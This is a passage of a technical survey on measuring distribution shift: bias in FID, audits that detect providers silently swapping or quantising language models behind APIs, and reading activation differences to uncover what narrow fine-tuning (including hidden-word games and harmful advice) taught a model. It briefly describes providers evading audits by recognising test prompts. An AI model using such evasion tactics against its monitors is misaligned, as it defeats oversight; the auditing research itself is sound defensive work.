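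Chen and colleagues worked out how much extrapolation helps when the features are normal and the reference is known. Their rates assume that no variance exceeds 1 and that the means are at most 1 apart. The usual estimate has an error of order √(d/n) + d²/n, where the second term is bias. Fitting a line reduces the bias to order d³/n², and fitting a curve with more powers of 1/n reduces it further. Their method, Relative Taylor Debiasing, estimates the terms of a series expansion from separate batches of images, because multiplying two independent, unbiased estimates of a number gives an unbiased estimate of its square, whereas squaring one estimate does not. This leaves only the error of order √(d/n), which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor.

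| Method | Samples for a fixed error | At d = 2,048 | Average estimate when the true value is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate | d² | 4,200,000 | 37.9 |
| Straight line | d^(3/2) | 93,000 | −9.1 |
| Second-order curve | d^(4/3) | 26,000 | 6.9 |
| Third-order curve | d^(5/4) | 14,000 | 4.8 |
| Relative Taylor Debiasing | d | 2,000 | 4.9 |

*Sample sizes omit constants. The last column is from a simulation by Chen and colleagues with 5,000 dimensions and 100,000 samples.*

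The straight line overcorrects so much in this simulation that it gives a negative distance. Chong and Forsyth's lines fitted well with 2,048 features, but a line may not be enough for a network with longer feature vectors.

Chen and colleagues also tested seven generators trained on ImageNet. Nobody knows the true FID of a real generator, so they used estimates from 300,000 images as the reference. With Inception features and 50,000 images, Relative Taylor Debiasing had the lowest average error. A second-order curve with 10,000 images was about as accurate as a straight line with 50,000. In some cases the usual estimate was still noticeably too high at 300,000 images.

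### A kernel alternative

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed replacing FID with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is the squared MMD between Inception features with the kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³.

KID has a simple estimator that is unbiased for any distribution. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the estimate was essentially zero at 2,000 images, where FID was still large. Because its kernel is cubic, KID compares third moments, such as skewness, as well as means and covariances. The time to compute it grows with the square of the number of images, n, so Bińkowski and colleagues averaged it over 100 subsets of 1,000 images.

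Chong and Forsyth note that few researchers had adopted KID and suggest this was because of its relatively high variance. In Bińkowski and colleagues' results, four generators trained on CIFAR-10 had KIDs between 0.026 and 0.028, with standard deviations of 0.001. FID was 37.5 for the best generator and about 40 for the other three, with standard deviations of at most 0.3, but a difference in bias could have produced some of that gap.

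### Using FID to raise an alarm

An auditor who only wants to know whether a generator has changed can ignore the bias, because the shuffled samples in a permutation test share it. What matters is the fluctuation. In the example with independent features of variance 1, the FID between two unchanged samples has a standard deviation of about d/n, or 0.2 at 10,000 images, although its average is 210. For a level of 5% and a power of 80%, a change that adds Δ to the true FID then takes about

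n = 2.5 d/Δ

images per sample. A mean shift of length 0.5 adds 0.25 and takes about 20,000 images. The squared length of the mean difference alone would detect it with about 1,300, because it leaves out the noise from two million covariance entries.

FID can, however, detect changes that leave the mean unchanged. If every standard deviation rises by 1%, the true FID is 0.2, and detecting the change with FID takes about 25,000 images. An auditor who thought to compare the average squared length of the feature vectors would need only about 38. FID is a reasonable choice when the auditor expects a change in the means or covariances but does not know where.

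### What two moments leave out

FID treats the features as normally distributed, so the number of samples it needs grows as d², or as d with the best correction, rather than exponentially with the dimension d. But it cannot detect any change that preserves the mean and the covariance matrix, however many images the auditor collects.

Such a change can be very large. Suppose the 2,048 features are independent, and each is standard normal before the change and equals −1 or 1 with equal probability after it. The means and covariances stay the same, so the true FID is zero, although the squared W2 distance between the two distributions is about 828. KID is also zero, because the third moments match too. A histogram of any one feature would show the change with a few dozen images.

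Real features are not normally distributed either. Bińkowski and colleagues point out that Inception's features are never negative and that about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. According to Chen and colleagues, Jayasumana and colleagues showed in 2024 that the features form several clusters. They also constructed distortions that made images look worse but improved their FID, so a generator could deteriorate without FID detecting it.

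### Recent replacements

Jayasumana and colleagues' measure, CMMD, changes both parts of FID by taking features from CLIP, a network trained on images and text, and comparing them by MMD (*TRIG*, 2026). *APEX* (2026) also drops the assumption that the features are normally distributed, but compares projections of them. Other researchers keep the FID formula and try to use it more carefully. *HistoFID* (2026), which evaluates generated images of tissue samples, uses the same sample size for each comparison and its reference. This removes the effect of n but not the part of the bias that depends on the generator.

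*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) attributes FID's shortcomings more to its features than to its formula. The best generators now get better FID scores than real validation images, but they score clearly worse than real images when the comparison uses six networks instead of only Inception. The paper recommends a score that combines the results from all six networks, though each result still uses only means and covariances.

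The choice of features also determines which changes an auditor can detect. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID is sensitive to how well the mix of generated images matches ImageNet's classes, which can be misleading for a face generator. Some detected shifts may come from image processing rather than the generator. *TRIG* cites a 2022 study by Parmar, Zhang and Zhu in which resizing and compressing images changed their features and therefore the score, so both samples need the same processing.

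*CADMA* objects that FID and CMMD each combine the quality of individual images with their variety in a single number. If a retrained generator produces sharper images of fewer kinds of object, the two effects can partly cancel, even when the score uses suitable features and has no bias. *HistoFID* therefore also reports precision and recall, which measure quality and variety separately.

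## Language-model APIs that change without notice

Most programs that use a large language model reach it through an application programming interface (API). They send prompts to a company's servers, which return completions billed by the token. Several companies may offer the same model, each through its own endpoint. A company can change the model behind its endpoint without telling customers, who receive only text and, from some endpoints, a few token probabilities.

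The number of requests needed to detect such a change depends heavily on what the auditor can observe. Model Equality Testing compares whole completions and works with any endpoint. Log probability tracking, which compares the probabilities of a single token, costs about a thousand times less and is more sensitive to small changes, but most endpoints do not return those probabilities.

### Comparing strings position by position

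Gao and colleagues use MMD, the kernel distance introduced earlier, and count similarity only between completions of the same prompt. The reference sample can come from published weights that the auditor runs locally or from the same endpoint at an earlier date.

The simplest kernel for strings equals 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, MMD measures whether exact repeats are more common within the samples than between them, like the coincidence tests for categories. Long completions may never repeat, however. Suppose two 50-token completions of the same prompt match at each position with probability 0.3, independently of the other positions. The probability that they are identical is about 10^(−26). If no completion occurs twice, the statistic is zero for the real samples and for every shuffle, so the test cannot detect a change.

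Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel, named after the Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. In the example, two completions share 15 of their 50 tokens on average, so every pair provides some information. Up to a scaling factor, the distance for one prompt is

MMD² = sum over positions i and tokens v of (p_i(v) − q_i(v))²,

where p_i(v) and q_i(v) are the probabilities that token v stands at position i in the reference and in the new completions. The test averages this over prompts. It has reduced a distribution over an astronomical number of strings to 50 distributions over single tokens.

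This reduction ignores how tokens at different positions depend on each other. If a model used to answer "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and now answers "red bus" or "blue car", again with equal probability, the distribution at each position is unchanged and MMD is zero. Real changes to a model would rarely leave the distribution at every position exactly the same.

### What 250 completions can detect

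To measure the test's power, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a random 100-character extract from Wikipedia in one of five languages. They limited completions to 50 tokens and set the significance level at 5%. The reference models were five full-precision versions of Llama and Mistral. The alternatives were the same models with weights stored in 4, 8 or 16 bits, or with a watermark (a hidden pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text).

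With an average of 10 completions per prompt, or 250 per sample, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across these alternatives. It needed fewer samples than the exact-match kernel, two standard tests for categorical data, and a much slower kernel that compares all substrings. Its power also fell the least as completions grew longer.

With 250 completions, the test had much lower power to detect 16-bit precision than the other changes. Rounding weights to 16 bits changes the output distribution very little, and many users would consider a 16-bit model genuine.

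Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, and power exceeded 50% after one pass through the data, which took 42 training steps. This was true even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so an auditor may detect fine-tuning without knowing its subject.

Replacing the model was even easier to detect. Models from different families divide text into different tokens, so here Gao and colleagues compared characters instead. Among 13 models, the test detected every replacement with 100% power except within the Llama family, where, for example, power was 75% for Llama-3.1 8B against Llama-3.1 70B.

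### Thirty-one endpoints in the summer of 2024

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four Llama models. Since a company might reasonably use either full or 16-bit precision, the researchers counted a difference only if the completions differed from both at the 1% significance level. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half of the repetitions showed a difference.

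Eleven endpoints failed on at least one set of prompts. Four were from Perplexity, three from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Testing the most expensive endpoint cost $0.14 with the Wikipedia prompts and $0.93 with a set of longer instructions.

Some of the differences were large. The distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the published weights was about 0.03, the same as the distance between Llama-3 8B and another company's model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Perplexity's completions were also less varied. In one example, all three of its samples cited the same publisher and year for a book, whereas those from the published weights did not.

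The 20 endpoints that passed may still have differed from the reference. Together AI disclosed that it stored weights at reduced precision, yet its endpoints passed every test. (The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.) *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models, and warns that passing the test does not prove that a service provides the model it claims to.

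### Partial substitution and a missing space

A provider can save money by sending some of its requests to a cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed completions from large Llama models with those from their 8-bit versions. When the 8-bit version supplied 20% of the completions, the power of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

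If the substitute answers a fraction f of requests, every difference p_i(v) − q_i(v) in the formula for MMD² is multiplied by f, so MMD² is multiplied by f². The noise in its estimate falls as 1/n, so the required sample grows as 1/f², as it did for a single score. A test that needs 250 completions to detect a full substitution needs about 6,250 when the substitute answers 20% of requests.

For smaller models, Cai and colleagues found power below 20% even when the 8-bit version answered every request. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' good results for 8-bit weights and suggests that power varies greatly with the model and rounding method.

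Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, try to get more from each paid API request. Their test uses many more local completions than API completions because local ones cost an auditor far less.

1. For each of 100 prompts, request one completion from the API and generate 100 with a trusted local copy.
2. Score each completion by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its tokens stand, using the average logarithm of the rank.
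3. Find where the API's completion falls among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, all places are equally likely.
4. Test whether the 100 places are spread evenly.

With the same 100 API requests, the rank test was generally more powerful than the Hamming test. Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over substitution rates from 0 to 100%. For 4-bit versions of the models, the rank test averaged 39% and the Hamming test 21% on Gemma, 59% and 50% on Mistral, and 64% and 63% on Llama. No method averaged more than 9% for the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

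A test that uses a string kernel can give a misleading result because of a small formatting difference. For Mistral served through Hugging Face's API, the Hamming test rejected in every trial, while the rank test rejected in 19%. Zhu and colleagues found that the API omitted the space at the start of each completion. This shifted every other character by one position, so otherwise similar completions no longer lined up. After they restored the space, the Hamming test rejected in 21% of trials.

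### Why identical requests give different results

Checking whether a fixed prompt always returns the same text is a simple test, but it can be unreliable even when the model always chooses its most probable token. Cai and colleagues tried it with 100 prompts on Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, and the API services' output never exactly matched the output the researchers generated locally.

Computers round the result of each arithmetic operation, so the order of a sum can change its value. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A language model computes millions of such sums for every token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and all later text depends on that token.

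The order of the sums can vary even on one machine. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that gives changing batch sizes as the main cause. Many engineers had blamed parallel processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software may divide its sums differently for different batch sizes, so one customer's result can depend on how many others are using the service. Large providers also spread requests over different kinds of hardware.

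The model's probabilities fluctuate between identical requests even when nobody has changed the model. An alarm triggered by any difference between two values would go off almost constantly. An auditor therefore has to treat each reported probability as a random draw and compare samples.

### One token and its probabilities

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) track log probabilities to detect changes in an API. They use the shortest possible request, the one-letter prompt "x".

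1. Ask for one token of output and for the log probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely candidates. Endpoints that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request N times for each of the two samples.
3. For every token that appears in any list, average its log probability in each sample. If a token is missing from a list, use the lowest value in that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
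4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. This is the statistic.
5. Use a permutation test to get a p-value.

One arbitrary prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning or rounding usually alters weights throughout the model, which shifts the output probabilities for almost any prompt. When Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, the longest did only about 1% better than the shortest.

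A log probability also contains far more information than the token itself. Suppose a token's probability rises from 30% to 31%. An auditor who counts how often the token appears needs about 33,000 requests per sample to detect this at the usual level and power, because the random choice of a token adds a lot of noise. An auditor who reads the log probability sees it rise from −1.204 to −1.171. If server noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, a figure chosen for illustration, the one-dimensional formula gives about 14 requests per sample, fewer by a factor of more than 2,000. Each list also reports several other tokens, whose probabilities may have changed too.

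### The benchmark of small changes

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, from five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 variants of each model, 290 in all, by fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, removing some weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They usually varied the size of the change by factors of two, from barely noticeable to severe.

They compared three methods with N = 10. Log probability tracking used ten requests per sample. Model Equality Testing used ten completions for each of its 25 prompts. The third method used 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, each asked ten times, and compared how often the answers were right.

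| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test, input and output | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

*Results on TinyChange, with costs at the price of GPT-4.1, from Chauvin and colleagues.*

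The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the statistic is larger for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the statistics were normal with equal spread, an AUC of 0.915 would correspond to a power of about 62% at the 5% level, and 0.670 to about 15%. These conversions are rough because the published values average over easy and hard variants.

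The yearly costs assume one request per prompt every hour, so collecting a sample of ten takes ten hours. Running a full test every hour would cost more, but the cost ratios between the methods would stay the same.

Log probability tracking costs over 2,000 times less than the algebra questions, but their intervals overlap, so the benchmark does not clearly show that it is more accurate overall. The low score for Model Equality Testing is consistent with its power of 77.4%, because many of the changes in TinyChange are much smaller than rounding weights to 4 or 8 bits. When Chauvin and colleagues removed weights, log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with as little as one weight in 1,024 missing, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed half.

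Every method had trouble detecting fine-tuning done with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular technique that uses fewer computing resources than ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that the model adds to them. On one model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it took 256 steps of LoRA to move them as far as one ordinary step. A provider's LoRA training may be much longer or use a higher learning rate, which would make it easier to detect.

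### Changes at 189 endpoints

At such low prices, Chauvin and colleagues could send hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each 24 hours of responses with the previous 24. Each sample covered a full day, so the daily cycle of server load affected both samples.

They identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had nine, while OpenAI had none at 19 endpoints. All but three of the changes affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

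They looked only for large changes. The average difference in log probability had to exceed 1, meaning the probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7, and be far outside the endpoint's usual range. This rule would have missed most changes as small as those in TinyChange. No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not answer.

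### What log probabilities leave out

The main obstacle is access. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and only 164 of 710 (23%) returned log probabilities. A provider can also stop returning them, or refuse requests for such short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

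A test that looks only at the first token can miss a change that comes later in the text. For example, if a provider makes a model stop sooner to save money at busy times, the first token's probabilities may stay the same.

An alarm also does not mean that the model has become worse. At one endpoint, the reported tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text. Cai and colleagues found that storing Llama-3 70B in 8 bits lowered its score on a broad test of knowledge from 78.2% to only 77.8%. A larger statistical distance is a somewhat better warning. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the distance between two endpoints explained 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on programming problems differed.

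### Near-ties as detectors

An auditor without log probabilities can choose prompts whose output tokens are more sensitive to changes in the model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for border inputs, which are prompts where two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely.

A language model gives each candidate token a score, and the temperature T controls how strongly it favours the highest. If one token's score is Δ above that of its only serious rival, the model chooses it with probability

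1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)).

Suppose the two tokens are tied and a small change to the model makes Δ equal to 0.01. At T = 1, the probability moves from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting this takes about 627,000 requests per sample. At T = 0.01, it moves to 73%, and detecting this takes about 66 requests per sample. If one token is clearly the most likely, a low temperature makes the change harder to detect, because the model chooses that token every time, before and after the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes ever easier to detect when the top tokens are tied and ever harder when they are not.

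Exact ties for the most likely token should almost never occur, but rounding makes them common, and the output then depends on server noise. The auditor finds inputs that produce such ties, called border inputs, by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that give more than one answer. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, and later checks each input with three new requests.

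Sending one prompt three times is not enough to detect a change, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers agree 25% of the time by chance. With five such prompts, the three answers agree for every prompt only once in 1,024 times. After a change that breaks the ties, the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, so 15 one-token requests can be enough to detect it.

On an extended version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, scored 0.61 at that price and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. Log probability tracking did slightly better than the method, but border inputs are much more widely available. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one for 78% of 131 endpoints.

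They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a newer, larger one. The earlier survey had weaker evidence for all 37 of its cases.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) sums the energy distance over a fixed set of prompts. In controlled tests, the method detected changes in model version, precision and serving software. The paper also found that the same model differed substantially between providers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the reasoning summaries that some services display.

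### When honest providers differ

All of these tests check for any difference, which suits an auditor comparing an endpoint with its own past. They are less suitable for checking a provider against published weights, because honest providers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, often without documenting them. An audit for model substitution has to tolerate these differences, which makes it less powerful.

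In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies tests for substitution while allowing for such choices. The method uses only one completion per prompt.

1. Run the claimed model locally and compute how surprising each completion is, compared with what the model would typically write. Express this as a number of standard deviations.
2. Adjust the temperature in that calculation until the average over all completions is zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, which shift the whole batch.
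3. Count the completions that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
4. Generate completions locally under 16 to 19 legitimate settings, and find how high the count can go without substitution. Raise an alarm if the endpoint exceeds the highest of these limits.

If the tokens came from the model at the fitted temperature, only about one completion in 740 would be that surprising. Completions from another model can be far more surprising, and the test counts them instead of averaging them with the rest. This is a large advantage when substitutions are rare. Similarly, a count of unexpected characters could have revealed Anthropic's token-generation fault.

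| Claimed model | Completions | Power | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | up to 30 tokens | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | up to 400 tokens | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | up to 30 tokens | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | up to 400 tokens | 100% | 6.9% |

*Power when a related model answers 10% of 200 requests, and the highest false-alarm rate at any of 26 honest endpoints, from API-TAIL.*

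TokenRhythm tested its own adaptations of the Hamming test and Zhu and colleagues' rank test, recalibrated to accept the same legitimate settings. Both had zero power against a 10% substitution on the short completions. The Hamming test had only two API completions per prompt in this comparison, but in a separate check on Qwen with ten per prompt, it still had zero power at substitution rates of up to 25%.

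API-TAIL also fails to detect some substitutions. Its power against an older Qwen model was 69% when an outside company served that model, but zero when the completions came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. Detection evidently depends on the substitute's settings as well as its weights.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also tries to distinguish model substitution from a change of settings. Its audit flagged 78% of real substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of switches between low and high reasoning effort in the same model. In *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a rejection shows an inconsistency only for the prompts, settings and dates tested.

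### Providers that recognise an audit

A dishonest provider could learn to recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues describe this tactic for public benchmarks, and it would work just as well against hourly requests consisting of the letter "x". Larger samples do not help, because the genuine model produces every response in the sample. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but expect that a provider caught doing this would suffer more than one that had only made an undisclosed change.

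Zhu and colleagues draw their prompts from real conversations and send each one only once, which makes the audit hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic. They did not test the audit against a provider that knew the method.

Cai and colleagues regard trusted execution environments as the most robust solution. Such an environment is an isolated part of a processor that can prove to customers which software and weights it is running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced tokens per second by less than 3%. Customers need no statistical test to identify the weights, but the provider has to install the hardware and agree to the checks.

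## Language-model activations before and after fine-tuning

An API customer sees text and sometimes a few probabilities, but anyone who has a language model's weights can also record its activations. Each layer produces one activation vector per token of text. These vectors have 768 to 2,048 coordinates in many small models and 4,096 in several models with seven or eight billion parameters, such as Qwen3-8B. A developer may want to know how fine-tuning has shifted the activations. Similarly, an operator may want to know how the text embeddings of incoming messages have shifted over time.

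### Measuring the intrinsic dimension

The number of samples needed to estimate a Wasserstein distance depends on the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which researchers usually estimate from the distances between neighbouring points. If an activation's nearest neighbour is at distance r1, its second nearest is at r2, and the points nearby are spread evenly over d dimensions, then (r1/r2)^d is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average logarithm of r2/r1 is then 1/d. The median of r2/r1 falls from 2 on a line to less than 1.04 in 20 dimensions.

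The TwoNN estimator takes the ratio of each point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours, averages the logarithm of that ratio over the sample, and inverts the result to estimate the intrinsic dimension. GRIDE generalises this method to more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th, which makes it less sensitive to small-scale noise.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used GRIDE to estimate the dimension of activations in five models with 4,096 coordinates per layer. They used samples of 10,000 text sequences, each 20 tokens long, and took the activation at the last token. The estimated dimension was on the order of 10 in every model. In most models it began to rise around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. Cheng and colleagues note that Valeriani and co-authors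 (2023) had found an early peak followed by a valley, but had tested only one language model.

Other measurements also put the intrinsic dimension of activations far below the model's width. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the TwoNN estimate peaked at 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates from 5 to 38 for widths from 768 to 4,096.

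Fine-tuning can change the dimension. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) compared fine-tuned models with models given examples only in the prompt. The dimensions were similar in the early layers, whatever the number of examples, but diverged from the middle layers onwards.

### How far to trust these estimates

The choice of texts and neighbours adds more uncertainty to a TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension than random error does. With 10,000 independent distance ratios, random error shifts an estimate of 20 by only about 0.2. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) studied both choices in Qwen3-8B and seven other models.

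The first comparison used 10,000 texts ending in nouns and 10,000 ending in prepositions. The nouns appeared to fill more dimensions. When each sample had 25 different final words, with 400 texts per word, the prepositions appeared to fill more.

The reversal happens because activations for the same word tend to cluster. Suppose there are m texts per final word, and GRIDE compares the neighbours numbered k/2 and k. If k is less than m, both neighbours can belong to the same word, and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. If k/2 is at least m, both must belong to other words, and the estimate describes how words differ from each other. The first comparison used k = 128, with about four texts per noun but more than 200 per preposition, so the noun estimate measured differences between words and the preposition estimate measured variation with context.

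The sample size can therefore change the result. With 100 final words and k = 128, a sample of 5,000 texts measures differences between final words, while a sample of 20,000 measures variation among texts with the same final word. A developer who compares a model with its fine-tuned version should use the same texts and the same k for both.

The measured dimension also depends on what each point represents. Cheng and colleagues used the last tokens from many texts and found that shuffling the words of a corpus lowered the dimension in the middle layers. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used all the tokens within one prompt and found that shuffling raised the dimension.

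In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise the more basic objection that estimates of intrinsic dimension do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. Nearly all neural-network layers are Lipschitz functions, which stretch distances by at most some fixed factor. Such functions cannot increase the true intrinsic dimension, yet the estimates rise through the early layers.

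This objection is less serious than it sounds for a sample-size calculation, because only the scales that the sample can resolve matter, as with the Wasserstein dimension. Suppose points lie on a flat sheet 1 unit long and 0.00001 units wide. A sample of 10,000 points looks one-dimensional. If a layer stretches the width by a factor of 100,000, the same sample looks two-dimensional, although the true dimension is two in both cases. The error of a Wasserstein distance estimated from the sample would also grow.

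Schulte and Rügamer also found a problem that is more serious for this purpose, which is that common estimators greatly underestimate high values. The estimators assume that points are evenly spread within the distance to the neighbours they use, but in 100 dimensions even the nearest of 10,000 points is typically far away. The published estimates are therefore better read as lower limits.

### What the Wasserstein rate would require

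The table puts the measured dimensions into the earlier rates, n^(−1/d) for estimating W1 and n^(−3/(2d)) for the best worst-case two-sample test.

| Intrinsic dimension | Error with 10,000 texts | Error with 1,000,000 texts | Texts to estimate W1 within 0.1 | Texts to detect a W1 difference of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 10^10 | 4.6 million |
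| 22 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 10^22 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 38 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 10^38 | 2 × 10^25 |

*Distances in units of the width of the region that the activations fill, with constants dropped.*

A Wasserstein distance between activations is feasible at the low end of the published range of dimensions, but not at 22, a common peak value. Each additional dimension multiplies the number of texts in the fourth column by ten, so if an estimator returns 22 when the correct value is 30, the number of texts will be too low by a factor of 100 million.

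### Running both models on the same texts

A developer with both sets of weights has a large advantage over someone who compares two separate samples, because the developer can run both models on the same text and subtract one activation from the other. This cancels much of the variation between texts.

Suppose that the two models' activations along some direction have a correlation of ρ across texts, and that fine-tuning moves the average by δ standard deviations. The one-dimensional formula becomes

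n = 15.68(1 − ρ)/δ².

For δ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9, the paired design needs about 40 texts, each run through both models, instead of 392 in each of two separate samples. A permutation test must preserve the pairing by randomly swapping the two labels within each text.

Detecting any change at all takes even fewer samples. A model's activations on the same text vary only through rounding, so a larger difference on a single text is enough. Testing whether the differences have a consistent direction is more useful, since that could show what the model has learned.

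Averaging is an efficient way to find such a direction. Each difference is the sum of a fixed vector c and a part that varies from text to text and typically has length s. Averaging n differences leaves c unchanged but shrinks the varying part to a length of about s/√n. If c has length s/10, it is about as long as the remaining noise at 100 texts and ten times as long at 10,000, regardless of the number of coordinates.

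### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, computed such averages for 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned invented facts from synthetic documents, six were trained on harmful advice, six were trained to play a game in which they hid a word, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. The underlying models had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

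The procedure used 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning.

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on each text and record the activations of the middle layer at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original activation from the fine-tuned one, and average the differences over all texts, separately for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average difference into words with Patchscope, a method that inserts a vector into a model and records which tokens the model then predicts.
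4. Add a multiple of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read the answers.

In step 3, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tuning. In step 4, the cat-loving model mentioned cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

Minder and colleagues tested how informative these results were by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. When allowed to ask the models up to five questions, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

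The traces were still informative when the comparison started from the base model, before any chat training. The total change was much larger in this comparison, but the agent did about as well, so the effects of the narrow training were still distinguishable from those of everything else the model had learned since. Later token positions, up to the 128th, were generally less informative than the first few.

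Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. All the examples in a narrow training dataset share a theme, so the model can reduce its training error by representing that theme all the time. When they replaced the fine-tuned activation along this direction with the original one, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text.

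With 10,000 texts, the sample was probably larger than detection alone would have required. Its purpose was to produce vectors clean enough to interpret.

### Directions chosen in advance

A developer worried about one trait, such as flattery, can choose a direction before fine-tuning starts. A simple way is to have the original model answer the same questions twice, once when told to flatter and once when told to be frank. The difference between the two average activations is the trait direction. Minder and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and co-authors on using representations of personas to control character traits during fine-tuning.

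The contrasting instructions can change the activations much more than the shift that the developer later wants to detect, so learning the direction takes fairly few answers. Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent coordinates with equal variance, and the average activations under the two instructions differ by five standard deviations. With 200 answers per instruction, sampling noise puts the estimated direction about 52 degrees off the true one. Detecting a later shift of half a standard deviation along the true direction then takes 166 outputs per sample, compared with 63 if the direction were known exactly. With 2,000 answers per instruction, it takes 73. The kernel test, which doesn't use a direction, needed about 1,830.

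The direction has to represent the same trait before and after fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues cite evidence that some behavioural directions stay the same between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, but a developer would have to check this for each trait. The developer would also have to compare the shift in activations with the model's answers, because behaviour may not change in proportion to the shift.

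### When the average hardly moves

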